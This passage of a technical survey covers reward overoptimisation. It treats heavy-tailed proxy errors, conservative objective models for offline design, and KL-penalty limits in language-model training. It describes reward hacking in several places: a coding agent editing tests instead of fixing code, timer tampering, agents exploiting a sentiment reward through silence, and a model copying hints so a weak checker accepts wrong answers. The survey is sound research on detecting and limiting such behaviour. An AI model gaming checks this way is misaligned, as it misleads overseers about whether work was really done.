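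Gui and colleagues checked how often real reward models fail in this way. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on public sets of 32 responses per prompt, with known correct answers. Accuracy rarely declined as N grew, and every decline was in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When one of them was given only the answers, accuracy on a set of 500 problems peaked at N = 4 and was six percentage points lower by N = 256.

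Harmful dependence therefore seems uncommon at small N. But best-of-256 is only about 4.5 nats from the reference, and training can take a policy much further.

### Training with artificially heavy tails

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, so they studied heavy tails in simulation. They simulated best-of-N with independent errors, combining two distributions for V with three moderately heavy-tailed ones for X. In five of the six cases, V peaked at an N of about 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked at around 100,000.

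Kwa and colleagues also trained a language model with one billion parameters. A reward model served as V, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a response contained the word "the". Training adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than normal. Later its responses consisted largely of that word, and the proxy score exceeded a billion. The KL target failed to protect quality here, but the error was extreme, and Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented the result.

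Zhang and colleagues compared the KL penalty with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 in their experiment with proxy scores raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. The proxy had 0.5 billion parameters and the gold model 1.7 billion. They standardised the proxy scores before transforming them, and also trained on untransformed scores. They ran each training run for up to 1,500 steps and tested on 128 held-out prompts every ten steps.

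With the heavy-tailed scores, the gold score collapsed under KL, but under orders 2 to 10 it rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that higher orders constrain more reliably when rewards are heavy-tailed.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tails, because the penalty coefficient was 1 in every run. Raising scores to the eighth power turns a score of 3 standard deviations into 6,561. If the original scores are normal, a policy that keeps only responses above 3 has a divergence of 6.6 nats from the reference. The divergence is the same for every order because all the responses it keeps have the same density ratio. This policy would not be worthwhile with the original scores, since it would gain about 3.3 and incur a penalty of 6.6. With the transformed scores, it would gain more than 6,500 for the same penalty. The transform therefore both made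 the tail heavier and made the penalty far weaker relative to the reward.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same prompt and usually rescales the rewards within that group, which would restore some of the balance. A run on the original scores with a much smaller coefficient would show how much of the collapse came from a weak penalty.

Raising the order can also strengthen the penalty, since Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. For a policy that produces a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, the penalty is 0.08 under KL and 4.6 under Rényi divergence of order 2. A KL coefficient 56 times as large would penalize this policy equally. The stable gold scores might therefore reflect a stronger constraint rather than a better kind of constraint. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters would need to try many KL coefficients and compare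 policies that reach the same proxy score.

In a second check, Zhang and colleagues added heavy-tailed random noise to the reward instead of transforming it. Gold scores were again stable, but the check covered only orders 2 to 10. It also had no KL run, so it can't show that KL would have done worse.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of responses, which the power transform preserves, so it would pick the same responses at every power. A heavy-tailed score is therefore not necessarily less accurate, and a proxy that is safe for best-of-N can still be dangerous for penalised training.

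In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the unaltered scores of a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to find outputs that this model overrates, which can include nonsense. Under KL, the upper tail of the scores grew heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Under orders 2 and 4, the tail was lighter, and both scores rose and levelled off.

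The penalty coefficient was again 1, so this comparison has the same weakness. It is still useful evidence that optimisation can produce extreme scores from a reward model whose family looks light-tailed in ordinary samples. But these tails were measured on the trained policy's outputs, whereas the theorems concern the tail under the reference policy.

### Automatic checkers and agents

Many developers now train models on tasks where a program checks the answer and scores it 0 or 1. If V is also 0 or 1, no error can exceed 1, so heavy tails are impossible. The important quantity is then how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

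Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the optimal policy under a KL penalty leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time and exploits a loophole in the checker once in a million attempts. At the optimum, exploits will make up only one in 100,000 accepted answers, however weak the penalty. If the problem is so hard that the reference policy solves it only once in ten million attempts, exploits will make up 91% of accepted answers. Real training may not reach this optimum, and could favour whichever kind of accepted answer it samples first.

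No published work seems to measure how heavy the tails of rewards or errors are for agents, which take many actions and use tools. A pass-or-fail test again rules out extreme errors, but some agents have rewards with no natural ceiling, such as trading profit or the speed of a program. An agent might achieve a real tenfold speedup of a program, but if it can tamper with the timer, the recorded speedup could be a millionfold.

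## Conservative objective models and tests on offline design problems

In offline design, an engineer looks for a better protein, alloy or robot body using only existing measurements, and cannot test new candidates until the search is over. The usual approach is to fit a neural network to the measurements, start from a known design and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest. This is gradient ascent on the proxy U, which is the predicted score, while V is the property a laboratory would measure.

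The search often exploits the network's errors on unfamiliar designs, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call "objective hacking" in their review of the field, *Offline Model-Based Optimization*. A dataset can leave almost all possible designs unfamiliar. Green fluorescent protein, for example, is a chain of 237 amino acids of 20 kinds, which allows about 10^308 sequences, and the standard dataset contains 56,086.

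Good average accuracy does not prevent this. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about a family of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. A computer can learn these functions from samples with a small average error, and could easily find the minimum if it could query them directly. Yet no algorithm with only a feasible number of samples can reliably find a point whose value is closer than about 1/2 to the minimum value. The samples contain too little information about where the minimum lies, and errors there hardly affect the average.

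Qian, Wang and colleagues prove that it is enough for the fitted model to be accurate along the path the search takes. For bowl-shaped functions, if the model's gradient is never wrong by more than ζ on a path of T steps, the result is within (G + ζ)D/√T + ζD of the minimum, where G is the steepest slope and D is the width of the search space. With G = D = 1, ζ = 0.05 and 10,000 steps, this is about 0.06. But the path depends on the fitted model, so nobody knows beforehand where the model has to be accurate.

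### Searching for overrated designs during training

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, avoid this problem by running the search while the model is still training. They call the resulting models conservative objective models (COMs).

1. Take designs from the dataset and run 50 steps of gradient ascent from each, using the current model. The endpoints are unmeasured designs that the model rates highly.
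2. Adjust the model to lower its average score at the endpoints and raise it on the data, while still fitting the measurements.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends. The endpoints move as the model changes.
4. Start from the best measured design, run 50 steps of ascent on the finished model and propose the result.

If D is the dataset, μ the distribution of endpoints and y a measured value, the loss is

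α · (E_μ[U] − E_D[U]) + ½ · E_D[(U − y)²]

The second half is ordinary regression, and the first half is the conservative part, weighted by α. Raising the scores on the data stops the model from lowering every score.

Suppose a design is a single number x with true value V = 1.5x − 0.5x², which peaks at x = 1.5. The dataset holds two designs, x = 0 with value 0 and x = 1 with value 1. The model is a straight line, U = a + bx, and ordinary regression gives U = x. Gradient ascent on U with a step size of 0.04 moves the design by 0.04b per step, so fifty steps from x = 1 end at x = 3, where U is 3 and V is 0.

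We now add the conservative terms with α = 0.5. Searches from the two measured designs end at 2 and 3, on average 2 units from where they started, so the conservative part of the loss is 0.5 × 2b = b. The regression part has zero gradient at first because the line fits the data perfectly. One training update with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers b from 1 to 0.9. This cuts the score at x = 3 from 3 to 2.7, but the score at x = 1 only from 1 to 0.9. The next searches end at 1.8 and 2.8, and the regression part starts to move the line back towards the data. Training settles at U = 0.4 + 0.2x.

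The table shows where training and search end for different weights. The best measured design has a value of 1.

| Weight α | Final model | Search from x = 1 ends at | U there | V there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 + 0.71x | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 + 0.56x | 2.11 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| 0.23 | 0.32 + 0.35x | 1.71 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.20x | 1.40 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
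| 5 | 0.49 + 0.02x | 1.05 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

With too little weight, the proposed design is worse than the best known one. With too much, the search hardly moves.

An engineer who can't measure V can't pick α from such a table. Trabucco and colleagues standardise the measured values and let training adjust α until the average score at the endpoints is at most τ above the average score on the data. They use τ = 0.5 for every continuous task and τ = 2 for every discrete one. In the example, half a standard deviation is 0.25, so τ = 0.5 leads to α = 0.23 and a good result.

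The constraint is convenient, but it compares the model's scores only with each other. If the true values at the endpoints averaged one standard deviation below the data, a τ of 0.5 would still let the model overestimate them by 1.5 standard deviations.

### The lower bound

Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the average of U over the endpoints is at most the average of V there. They assume that V changes at a limited rate, that U does too, though its limit may be much higher, and that the search includes some noise, so it could end anywhere. They also assume that the network behaves like an extremely wide one, whose outputs respond linearly to small training updates.

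The bound applies to an average over searches that start from all the measured designs. It holds for the single design that an engineer would build only with an extra allowance, which grows with the maximum slope of U and with that design's distance from the other endpoints. The bound also covers only searches no longer than those used in training, which is why the final search has the same 50 steps.

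In the example with α = 0.5, the two endpoints are 0.4 and 1.4. U averages 0.58 there and V averages 0.82, so the bound holds. But the model scores the measured design x = 0 at 0.4, although its true value is 0.

The proof also relies on the conservative terms lowering the average endpoint score at every update, which its assumptions do not guarantee. In a straight-line model with a measured design at x = −2 and an endpoint at x = −1, for example, the conservative terms reduce the slope b and leave the intercept a unchanged, which raises the score at −1. Standardising the inputs to average zero, as Trabucco and colleagues do, removes this problem for straight lines, but not necessarily for neural networks.

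### How this differs from a penalty on distance

If a model could set the score of each design independently, conservative training would just be a penalty on distance. Minimising the loss one design at a time gives

U(x) = y(x) − α · (μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

where μ(x) and D(x) are the shares of endpoints and of data at x. The ratio μ/D is a density ratio. Averaged over the endpoints, the altered score is the measured value minus α times the chi-squared divergence of μ from D, the same kind of pessimism that Huang and colleagues apply to language models. A design with no data would have no lower limit on its score.

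A neural network can't set each design's score independently, because its parameters affect many designs. In a linear model with several inputs, the consequence is that conservative training keeps only a fraction s²/(s² + αc) of the fitted slope in each independent direction. Here s² is the variance of the data in that direction, and c is how far the search travels per unit of slope. In the example above, s² is 0.25 and c is 2. With αc = 1, the model keeps 80% of the slope in a direction with variance 4, but only 4% in a direction with variance 0.04.

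Suppose the measured robots have legs of many different lengths and nearly identical feet. Conservative training then lets the search lengthen the legs, perhaps beyond any in the dataset, but almost stops it from changing the feet. A penalty on ordinary distance from the starting design would restrain both changes equally.

A KL penalty relative to normally distributed data would also allow larger changes to the legs. But its optimum is at a fixed distance, while the conservative model's score keeps rising with leg length for as long as the search runs. That helps if longer legs keep making the robot faster, but the data can't show whether they do.

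### Conservative Q-learning and the pessimism principle

COMs adapt a method from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. The agent usually learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. During training, it sets each estimate to the immediate reward plus the highest estimate for any action in the next state. An overestimate for an action missing from the record therefore spreads to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.1 at every step adds up to about 10.

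Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced conservative Q-learning in 2020. It adds the same pair of terms to the loss, lowering Q for actions the policy being trained would choose and raising it for actions in the dataset. With enough weight on these terms, the average Q under the policy is a lower bound on the policy's true value. Design problems are easier in one respect, because each design has its own measured score and so errors do not accumulate from step to step.

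Both methods follow the principle of pessimism, which is to choose whatever has the best guaranteed value. Suppose we know a margin Γ(x) such that U(x) is within Γ(x) of V(x) for every design. Let x* be the truly best design, and let x̂ be the one that maximises U − Γ. Then

V(x̂) ≥ U(x̂) − Γ(x̂) ≥ U(x*) − Γ(x*) ≥ V(x*) − 2Γ(x*)

The shortfall depends only on the uncertainty about the best design. It doesn't matter how badly the model overrates other designs, as long as Γ is large enough there. If we maximised U alone, the shortfall could be as large as Γ(x*) plus the margin at the chosen design, which might be enormous.

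For example, suppose the best design has a true value of 10, a score of 10 and a margin of 1, and another has a true value of 2, a score of 15 and a margin of 14. Maximising U selects the second design, but maximising U − Γ selects the first, because its U − Γ is 9 and the second's is 1.

This approach is common in recent work. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) fits a model that estimates its own uncertainty, then runs an evolutionary search for the design with the highest lower confidence bound. According to the paper, the method achieves state-of-the-art results on the standard benchmark.

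Uncertainty can also count in a design's favour. *Extensive antibody search with whole spectrum black-box optimization* contrasts Bayesian optimisation, which treats uncertainty as an opportunity, with methods that treat it as a risk and stay where data are plentiful. Trying uncertain designs makes more sense for a team that can measure them soon and learn from failures than for one that has to commit to its choice and can't benefit from what it learns.

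### Ensembles

A popular way to set the margin Γ is to train several models from different random starts and use their disagreement. The conservative score is then either the lowest of the models' scores or their average minus a multiple of their spread.

In the original tests of COMs, gradient ascent on a single ordinary model had an average normalised score of 0.750 over seven tasks. Using the lowest prediction among several models raised this to 0.829, and using their average prediction raised it to 0.852. COMs scored 0.985. Averaging ordinary models, which adds no pessimism, therefore gave over 40% of the improvement that COMs did.

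An ensemble detects an error only if its members' predictions differ. Models with the same architecture, fitted to the same data, may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This probably happened with the Ant robot in the 2026 comparison below, where using the lowest score from an ensemble did no better than using a single model.

The evidence from language models is similar. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which used a gold reward model, found that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-N. Under reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models in an ensemble could share errors.

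### Restricting the distribution of designs

Instead of changing the proxy, an engineer can keep the proposed designs close to the measured ones. Brookes, Park and Listgarten did this in 2019 with conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS). They fit a generative model Q to the measured designs, then gradually shift it towards designs that the proxy expects to meet some target S. The distribution they aim for follows from Bayes' rule:

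P(x | S) = Q(x) · P(S | x) / P(S)

Conditioning on S can make no design more than 1/P(S) times as likely as before. This protection weakens as the target becomes more ambitious, because P(S) falls. If the proxy gives a definite yes or no for each design, P(x | S) is the distribution a quantilizer samples from.

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain the proxy as the search moves, giving more weight to measured designs that resemble the current proposals. They describe this as a game between the search and the proxy. If the proxy's average absolute error under the current search distribution is ε, the average proxy score is within ε of the average true value. They point out that a small ε makes the score trustworthy but does not ensure that it is high.

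The weights are density ratios, so this works only while the search stays fairly close to the data. N weighted measurements are roughly as informative as N/(1 + χ²) unweighted ones, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. At a divergence of 1,000, 10,000 designs are about as informative as ten.

Neither method did well in the tests of COMs. CbAS averaged 0.699 and the retrained version 0.687, both below plain gradient ascent. Trabucco and colleagues blame the difficulty of modelling the set of valid designs. One task was to choose the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a simulated hopping robot. The best set of weights in the dataset scored 1.0, but neither method exceeded 0.15.

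### Results on the standard tasks

The seven tasks come from the Design-Bench collection. All except the hopping-robot task hide the best designs from the optimiser, and each provides a way to score new ones. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the worst and 1 the best in the full dataset, including any hidden part. A new design can therefore score above 1. Each method proposes 128 designs, and its result is the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs.

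On average, COMs scored 1.16 times as high as the next-best method, and about 1.3 times as high on the hopping robot. They were the only method to beat the best training design on every task. Trabucco and colleagues count them as best on four of the seven tasks, but they count any result within one standard deviation of the top as best. By that count, a method that trains a generative model to produce designs for a given score was also best on four.

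Reporting the best of 128 designs assumes that someone can build and test all 128. The median design gives a better idea of what to expect from building just one.

| Task | Best measured design | Gradient ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
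| DNA, 8 bases (TF-Bind-8) | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| DNA, 50 bases (UTR) | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

Conservative training prevented most or all of the damage that gradient ascent did on the two robot-body tasks, but only about a third of it on the hopping robot. The median proposal was still worse than the best known design on three of the six tasks. The hopping robot was one of them, so an engineer with a single attempt at it should have kept the old controller.

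Later comparisons have been less favourable. Qian, Wang and colleagues ranked 25 methods on five of the tasks, again by the best of 128 designs. The table includes CMA-ES, which runs an evolutionary search on an ordinary model, and their own method, UGTL.

| Task | Best measured design | Gradient ascent | Ensemble minimum | CMA-ES | COMs | UGTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.273 | 0.282 | 1.712 | 0.916 | 0.958 |
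| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.853 | 0.884 | 0.725 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.463 | 0.460 | 0.535 |
| TF-Bind-8 | 0.439 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| TF-Bind-10 | 0.467 | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.641 | 0.644 | 0.674 |
| Average rank out of 25 | – | 12.0 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 3.1 |

COMs ranked only slightly ahead of gradient ascent on average. They lost to it on superconductors and TF-Bind-8 and were level with it on TF-Bind-10. Average rank doesn't reflect the size of each win or loss, though. Gradient ascent beat COMs by at most 0.05, but on the Ant task it lost by 0.64 and ended far below the best known design, so a cautious engineer might reasonably prefer COMs.

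Caution doesn't help on TF-Bind-8 because there are only about 65,000 DNA sequences of eight bases, and the dataset contains half of them. Almost every new sequence is similar to some in the data, so an ordinary model is unlikely to make many large errors. The Ant dataset, by contrast, has 10,004 designs in a space with 60 continuous dimensions.

CMA-ES had the highest Ant score, but its scores had a standard deviation of 0.754 across runs. On D'Kitty, it ended well below the best measured design. We would expect these results from a search that doesn't account for uncertainty and sometimes finds a good design by chance.

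The leading methods also restrain the search, but in other ways. UGTL links measured designs into short paths of rising scores, trains a generative model on the paths and has it extend them. Every generated path begins with measured designs, and an ensemble's uncertainty affects how the paths are built. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and Lyu, 2025) came second, with an average rank of 4.8. Its method trains the model to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their scores. A search depends only on which designs are better, so some of the effort spent on predicting exact scores is wasted.

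### Faults in the benchmarks

Some of these results are weak evidence of how real designs would perform. In the superconductor task, the "true" score is the prediction of a random forest, a model whose output is always an average of values from its training data. Even an absurd chemical formula can't score below the worst material in the dataset, and it will often get a middling score when a laboratory test would give a worse result. The task therefore can't fully penalise a search for leaving the data, and it is one of the two tasks where gradient ascent clearly beat COMs.

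*ExPT* (2023) dropped the superconductor task because the random forest's scores correlated only weakly with the measured ones. It also dropped the hopping robot task, where COMs had their largest win, because the benchmark's scores were inconsistent with the values in the dataset. It dropped a third task, on drug-like molecules, because all methods scored nearly the same. The original protein task has a similar problem, since eight of the ten methods scored either 0.864 or 0.865.

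Kim and colleagues note that scientific design tasks often rely on this kind of approximate scoring. TF-Bind is an exception, because laboratories have measured every possible sequence. *Design-Bench* (2022) reports that simple baselines such as CMA-ES and plain gradient ascent did comparatively well, and concludes that the field needs more careful tuning and standardisation.

### Stability over many steps

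A search passes through many designs, and the engineer has to decide which to build. With an ordinary model, the true score on the original tasks rose at first but soon fell as the search continued. With COMs it stayed high, so the number of search steps mattered much less. This is valuable because, as with early stopping, the engineer can't see when the true score peaks.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *SOO-Bench* around this problem. Its tasks include space-mission planning and industrial design, and experimenters can choose how many of the best and worst designs to hide. The researchers ran each search for 150 steps. One of their measures of stability is the average true score during the run relative to the best score reached.

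The retrained version of CbAS got a perfect 1.00 for stability on all four unconstrained space-mission tasks because it never improved on the best measured design. On a trajectory to Saturn, where scores are negative and higher is better, it stayed at −195, while CMA-ES reached −57 by step 50. To avoid rewarding such results, Qian, Zhu and colleagues combine the stability measure with one that compares the run with the best measured design.

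They also tested a version of COMs adapted to problems with constraints. It was fairly stable in some cases but often got stuck on poor designs, which they attribute to overly strict constraints. Some other methods that had looked stable got worse between steps 100 and 150, as the search reached regions without data.

### A laboratory test on antibodies

Computer benchmarks can't show whether a cell will make a designed protein. In *Safe model based optimization balancing exploration and reliability for protein sequence design*, Takizawa, Mori and colleagues (2025) tested pessimism on real antibodies. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ for each sequence, to measurements of how strongly antibodies bound to a target protein. They ran the same search twice, once to maximise μ and once to maximise ρμ − σ, where ρ sets the tolerance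 for risk.

The team made the top 48 sequences from each search. Cells produced nearly all of the 48 designs from the cautious search, and five of these gave a higher binding signal than any antibody in the training data. The other 48 had higher predicted binding, but cells produced so little of them that the team could not measure whether they bound.

The proxy in this experiment predicted binding but not whether cells could make the antibody, so a more accurate model of binding alone would not have solved the problem. The uncertainty penalty helped because it favored antibodies similar to known ones, which can usually be made. Staying near the data can therefore protect properties missing from the proxy, as long as the existing designs have them.

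This result comes from one target and one pair of searches, and Takizawa and colleagues leave a comparison with COMs to future work. In a separate computer test on green fluorescent protein, the penalty kept proposals closer to the original sequence, but predicted brightness did not differ statistically significantly between the two methods.

### Stronger searches and heavy-tailed errors

COMs correct the overestimates that 50 steps of gradient ascent can find. In the straight-line example with α = 0.5, the finished model is U = 0.4 + 0.2x, which still slopes upwards, so a longer search after training would keep increasing x.

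| Steps from x = 1 | Design reached | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.68 | 1.12 |
| 125 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 5 | 1.40 | −5.00 |

After 250 steps, the search reaches the same bad design that the search with an ordinary model reached after 50, so conservative training has only slowed it down. A neural network could do better than a straight line by learning to slope downwards beyond the data, and the stability of COMs on the original tasks suggests that this sometimes happens.

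Heavy tails widen the gap between the largest error found in training and the largest found by a stronger search. Suppose that errors on unfamiliar designs are independent, and that the search used in training effectively compares 10,000 designs while the stronger one compares a billion. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the largest errors found will be about 3.7 and 6. If the errors are heavy-tailed, with a probability of t^−3 of exceeding t, the largest will be about 22 and 1,000. In that case, the model would learn almost nothing from training against the weaker search about the size of the errors that the stronger one exploits.

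The same problem affects the margin Γ in the pessimism principle. Γ has to hold for every design the search might consider, so under a power law it must grow rapidly with the strength of the search. Disagreement among a handful of models is unlikely to be large enough to serve as Γ.

Gradient ascent follows the slope of U directly to an overrated design, however unlikely that design would be as a random draw from the data. Rarity therefore doesn't give the protection it gives in language-model training, where a policy has to sample a response before it can learn to repeat it.

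Errors near the data can only be so large. If U changes by at most L̂ per unit of distance and V by at most L, and the model fits a measured design exactly, then the error at distance r from that design is at most (L̂ + L) · r. Fifty small steps keep r small, so much of the safety of COMs comes from the limit on steps. An engineer who passes the finished model to a more powerful optimiser, or lets the search run longer, loses both that protection and the lower bound.

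## What reference policies allow in the training of large language models

A KL penalty protects against an exploit only if the exploit is rare under the reference policy. In language-model training, the reference is a trained model, so the protection depends on how that model behaves in situations its data did not cover.

### How likely an exploit can become

Suppose the reference policy exploits a fault in the proxy with probability e per response, and the trained policy does so with probability p. If we sort responses into exploits and everything else, the KL divergence K between the two policies is at least

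p · log(p/e) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − e))

This is at least p · log(1/e) − log 2, because the entropy of a two-way split never exceeds log 2. Therefore

p ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/e)

| Exploit's probability under the reference | Limit at 1 nat | At 5 nats | At 10 nats | At 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 37% | none | none | none |
| One in 10,000 | 18% | 62% | none | none |
| One in a million | 12% | 41% | 77% | none |
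| One in a billion | 8% | 27% | 52% | 99.9% |

With a KL budget of 5 nats, an exploit that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy can reach a probability of at most 41%, and some policies come very close to that. A one-in-a-hundred exploit can become certain, since that takes only 4.6 nats. The formula overestimates the maximum for small budgets. At 0.1 nats, it gives 5.7% for the one-in-a-million exploit, while the exact maximum is 1.2%.

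A KL penalty also limits how far training can move a model from the reference. Moya and colleagues consider a checker that accepts or rejects each answer, and exact gradient ascent that starts at the reference. The penalised objective never falls during such training, so the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − a)/β, where a is the starting acceptance rate. If a is 50%, β = 0.04 allows up to 12.5 nats. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, treats this β as strong regularisation. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses β = 0.001 for school mathematics, which allows up to 500 nats at the same acceptance rate. That limit is too loose to protect against any exploit a model might plausibly find.

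The danger is greatest on problems the model can't solve. If an exploit is the only way to get an answer accepted, exponential tilting multiplies its odds by e^(1/β). At β = 0.04, the optimal policy would almost always use an exploit that has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. Keeping the exploit's probability below 1% would require a β of about 0.11 or more.

A long response can use its whole KL budget on one token. Suppose a coding agent writes 20,000 tokens, and at one of them it either continues fixing the program or starts editing the tests. Raising the probability of editing the tests from one in a million to nearly one uses 13.8 nats. If the model then edits the tests as the reference model would, the remaining tokens add nothing. The average over the response is 0.0007 nats per token, which would look negligible in a training log.

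### Why a learned reference leaves room for exploits

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if the reference model imitates people well, e need not be tiny, even if those people would never use the exploit.

Imitation training keeps KL(people‖model) small, but safety depends on KL(new policy‖people). Suppose the model takes some action 1% of the time that people never take, and otherwise matches them. KL(people‖model) is about 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model, but KL(new policy‖people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never take.

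Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the observed behaviour. It gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2^−n, so it favours simple explanations. For each program that imitates people, there is another that does the same until some event first happens, then pursues the reward as effectively as possible. Until the event, both programs fit the data equally well, so the imitator can't rule the second one out.

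The second program is longer only because it also describes the event, the reward and a search procedure. If that description took 20 bits, the imitator would give the switch a weight of about one in a million, and making the switch would add at most 13.9 nats to a policy's KL divergence. After the switch, the divergence would not grow any further, however long the policy kept running. A real planning program would need far more than 20 bits, but a long-running agent may also have a large KL budget. A budget of 0.05 nats per token would be enough for a 500-bit switch after about 7,000 tokens.

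More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They don't think replacing KL with another common distance would solve the problem. They prove that under a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

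### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment model scored the reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

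They first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a strength that worked. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. So they built the agent so that it could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

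The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and its short length left room for many more replies in the conversation. The 20-nat agents used much of their KL budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it added little to the KL divergence. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agents used almost all of their budget on the same change but only partly succeeded.

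In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the untrained teacher better than the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time and better than the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as in the shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, even though the KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

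A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agents were probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour even though they stayed within 10 nats of the model.

The experiment supports the claim that a language model can shift to a simple pattern that people would rarely follow while staying within a small KL budget. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the highest-reward policies are usually simple. Silence happened to be simple, and it earned a high reward because of how the reward was set up.

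### A reference that asks for help

A proposed alternative is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives 60% and 40%, the imitator takes the first action with probability 60% and the second with probability 10%. With the remaining 30% probability, it asks a person what to do.

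If the set of models includes the true model of the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the people. If they would never take an action, any policy within a finite budget also gives it probability zero.

The drawback is that people have to stay available to help. An earlier theorem shows that the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare, but they need not stop. If the probability fell as t^−0.4, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the agent would still ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

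Cohen and colleagues also know of no practical way to compute the pessimistic imitator. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble may leave out a plausible model. They accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

### Distance without direction

Even a trustworthy reference policy does not identify which accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues point out that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not determine whether it moves towards correct answers or towards errors that the checker accepts. The earlier bound of s√(2K) limits the change in the probability of accepted errors to √(K/2) in either direction, which is tighter than the formula above only for very small budgets.

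No correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct answers. Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted answers would leave the checker's feedback and the penalty unchanged, so an update that reduces errors under one labelling reduces correct answers under the other.

A KL penalty can raise the error rate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with an unreliable checker and finds that the simplest form of the KL term pulls the odds of a bad answer back towards their value under the reference policy. This helps if training has made bad answers more common, but does harm if it has made them rarer.

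Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to a rule. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on examples, 30% of which copied the hint. After reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

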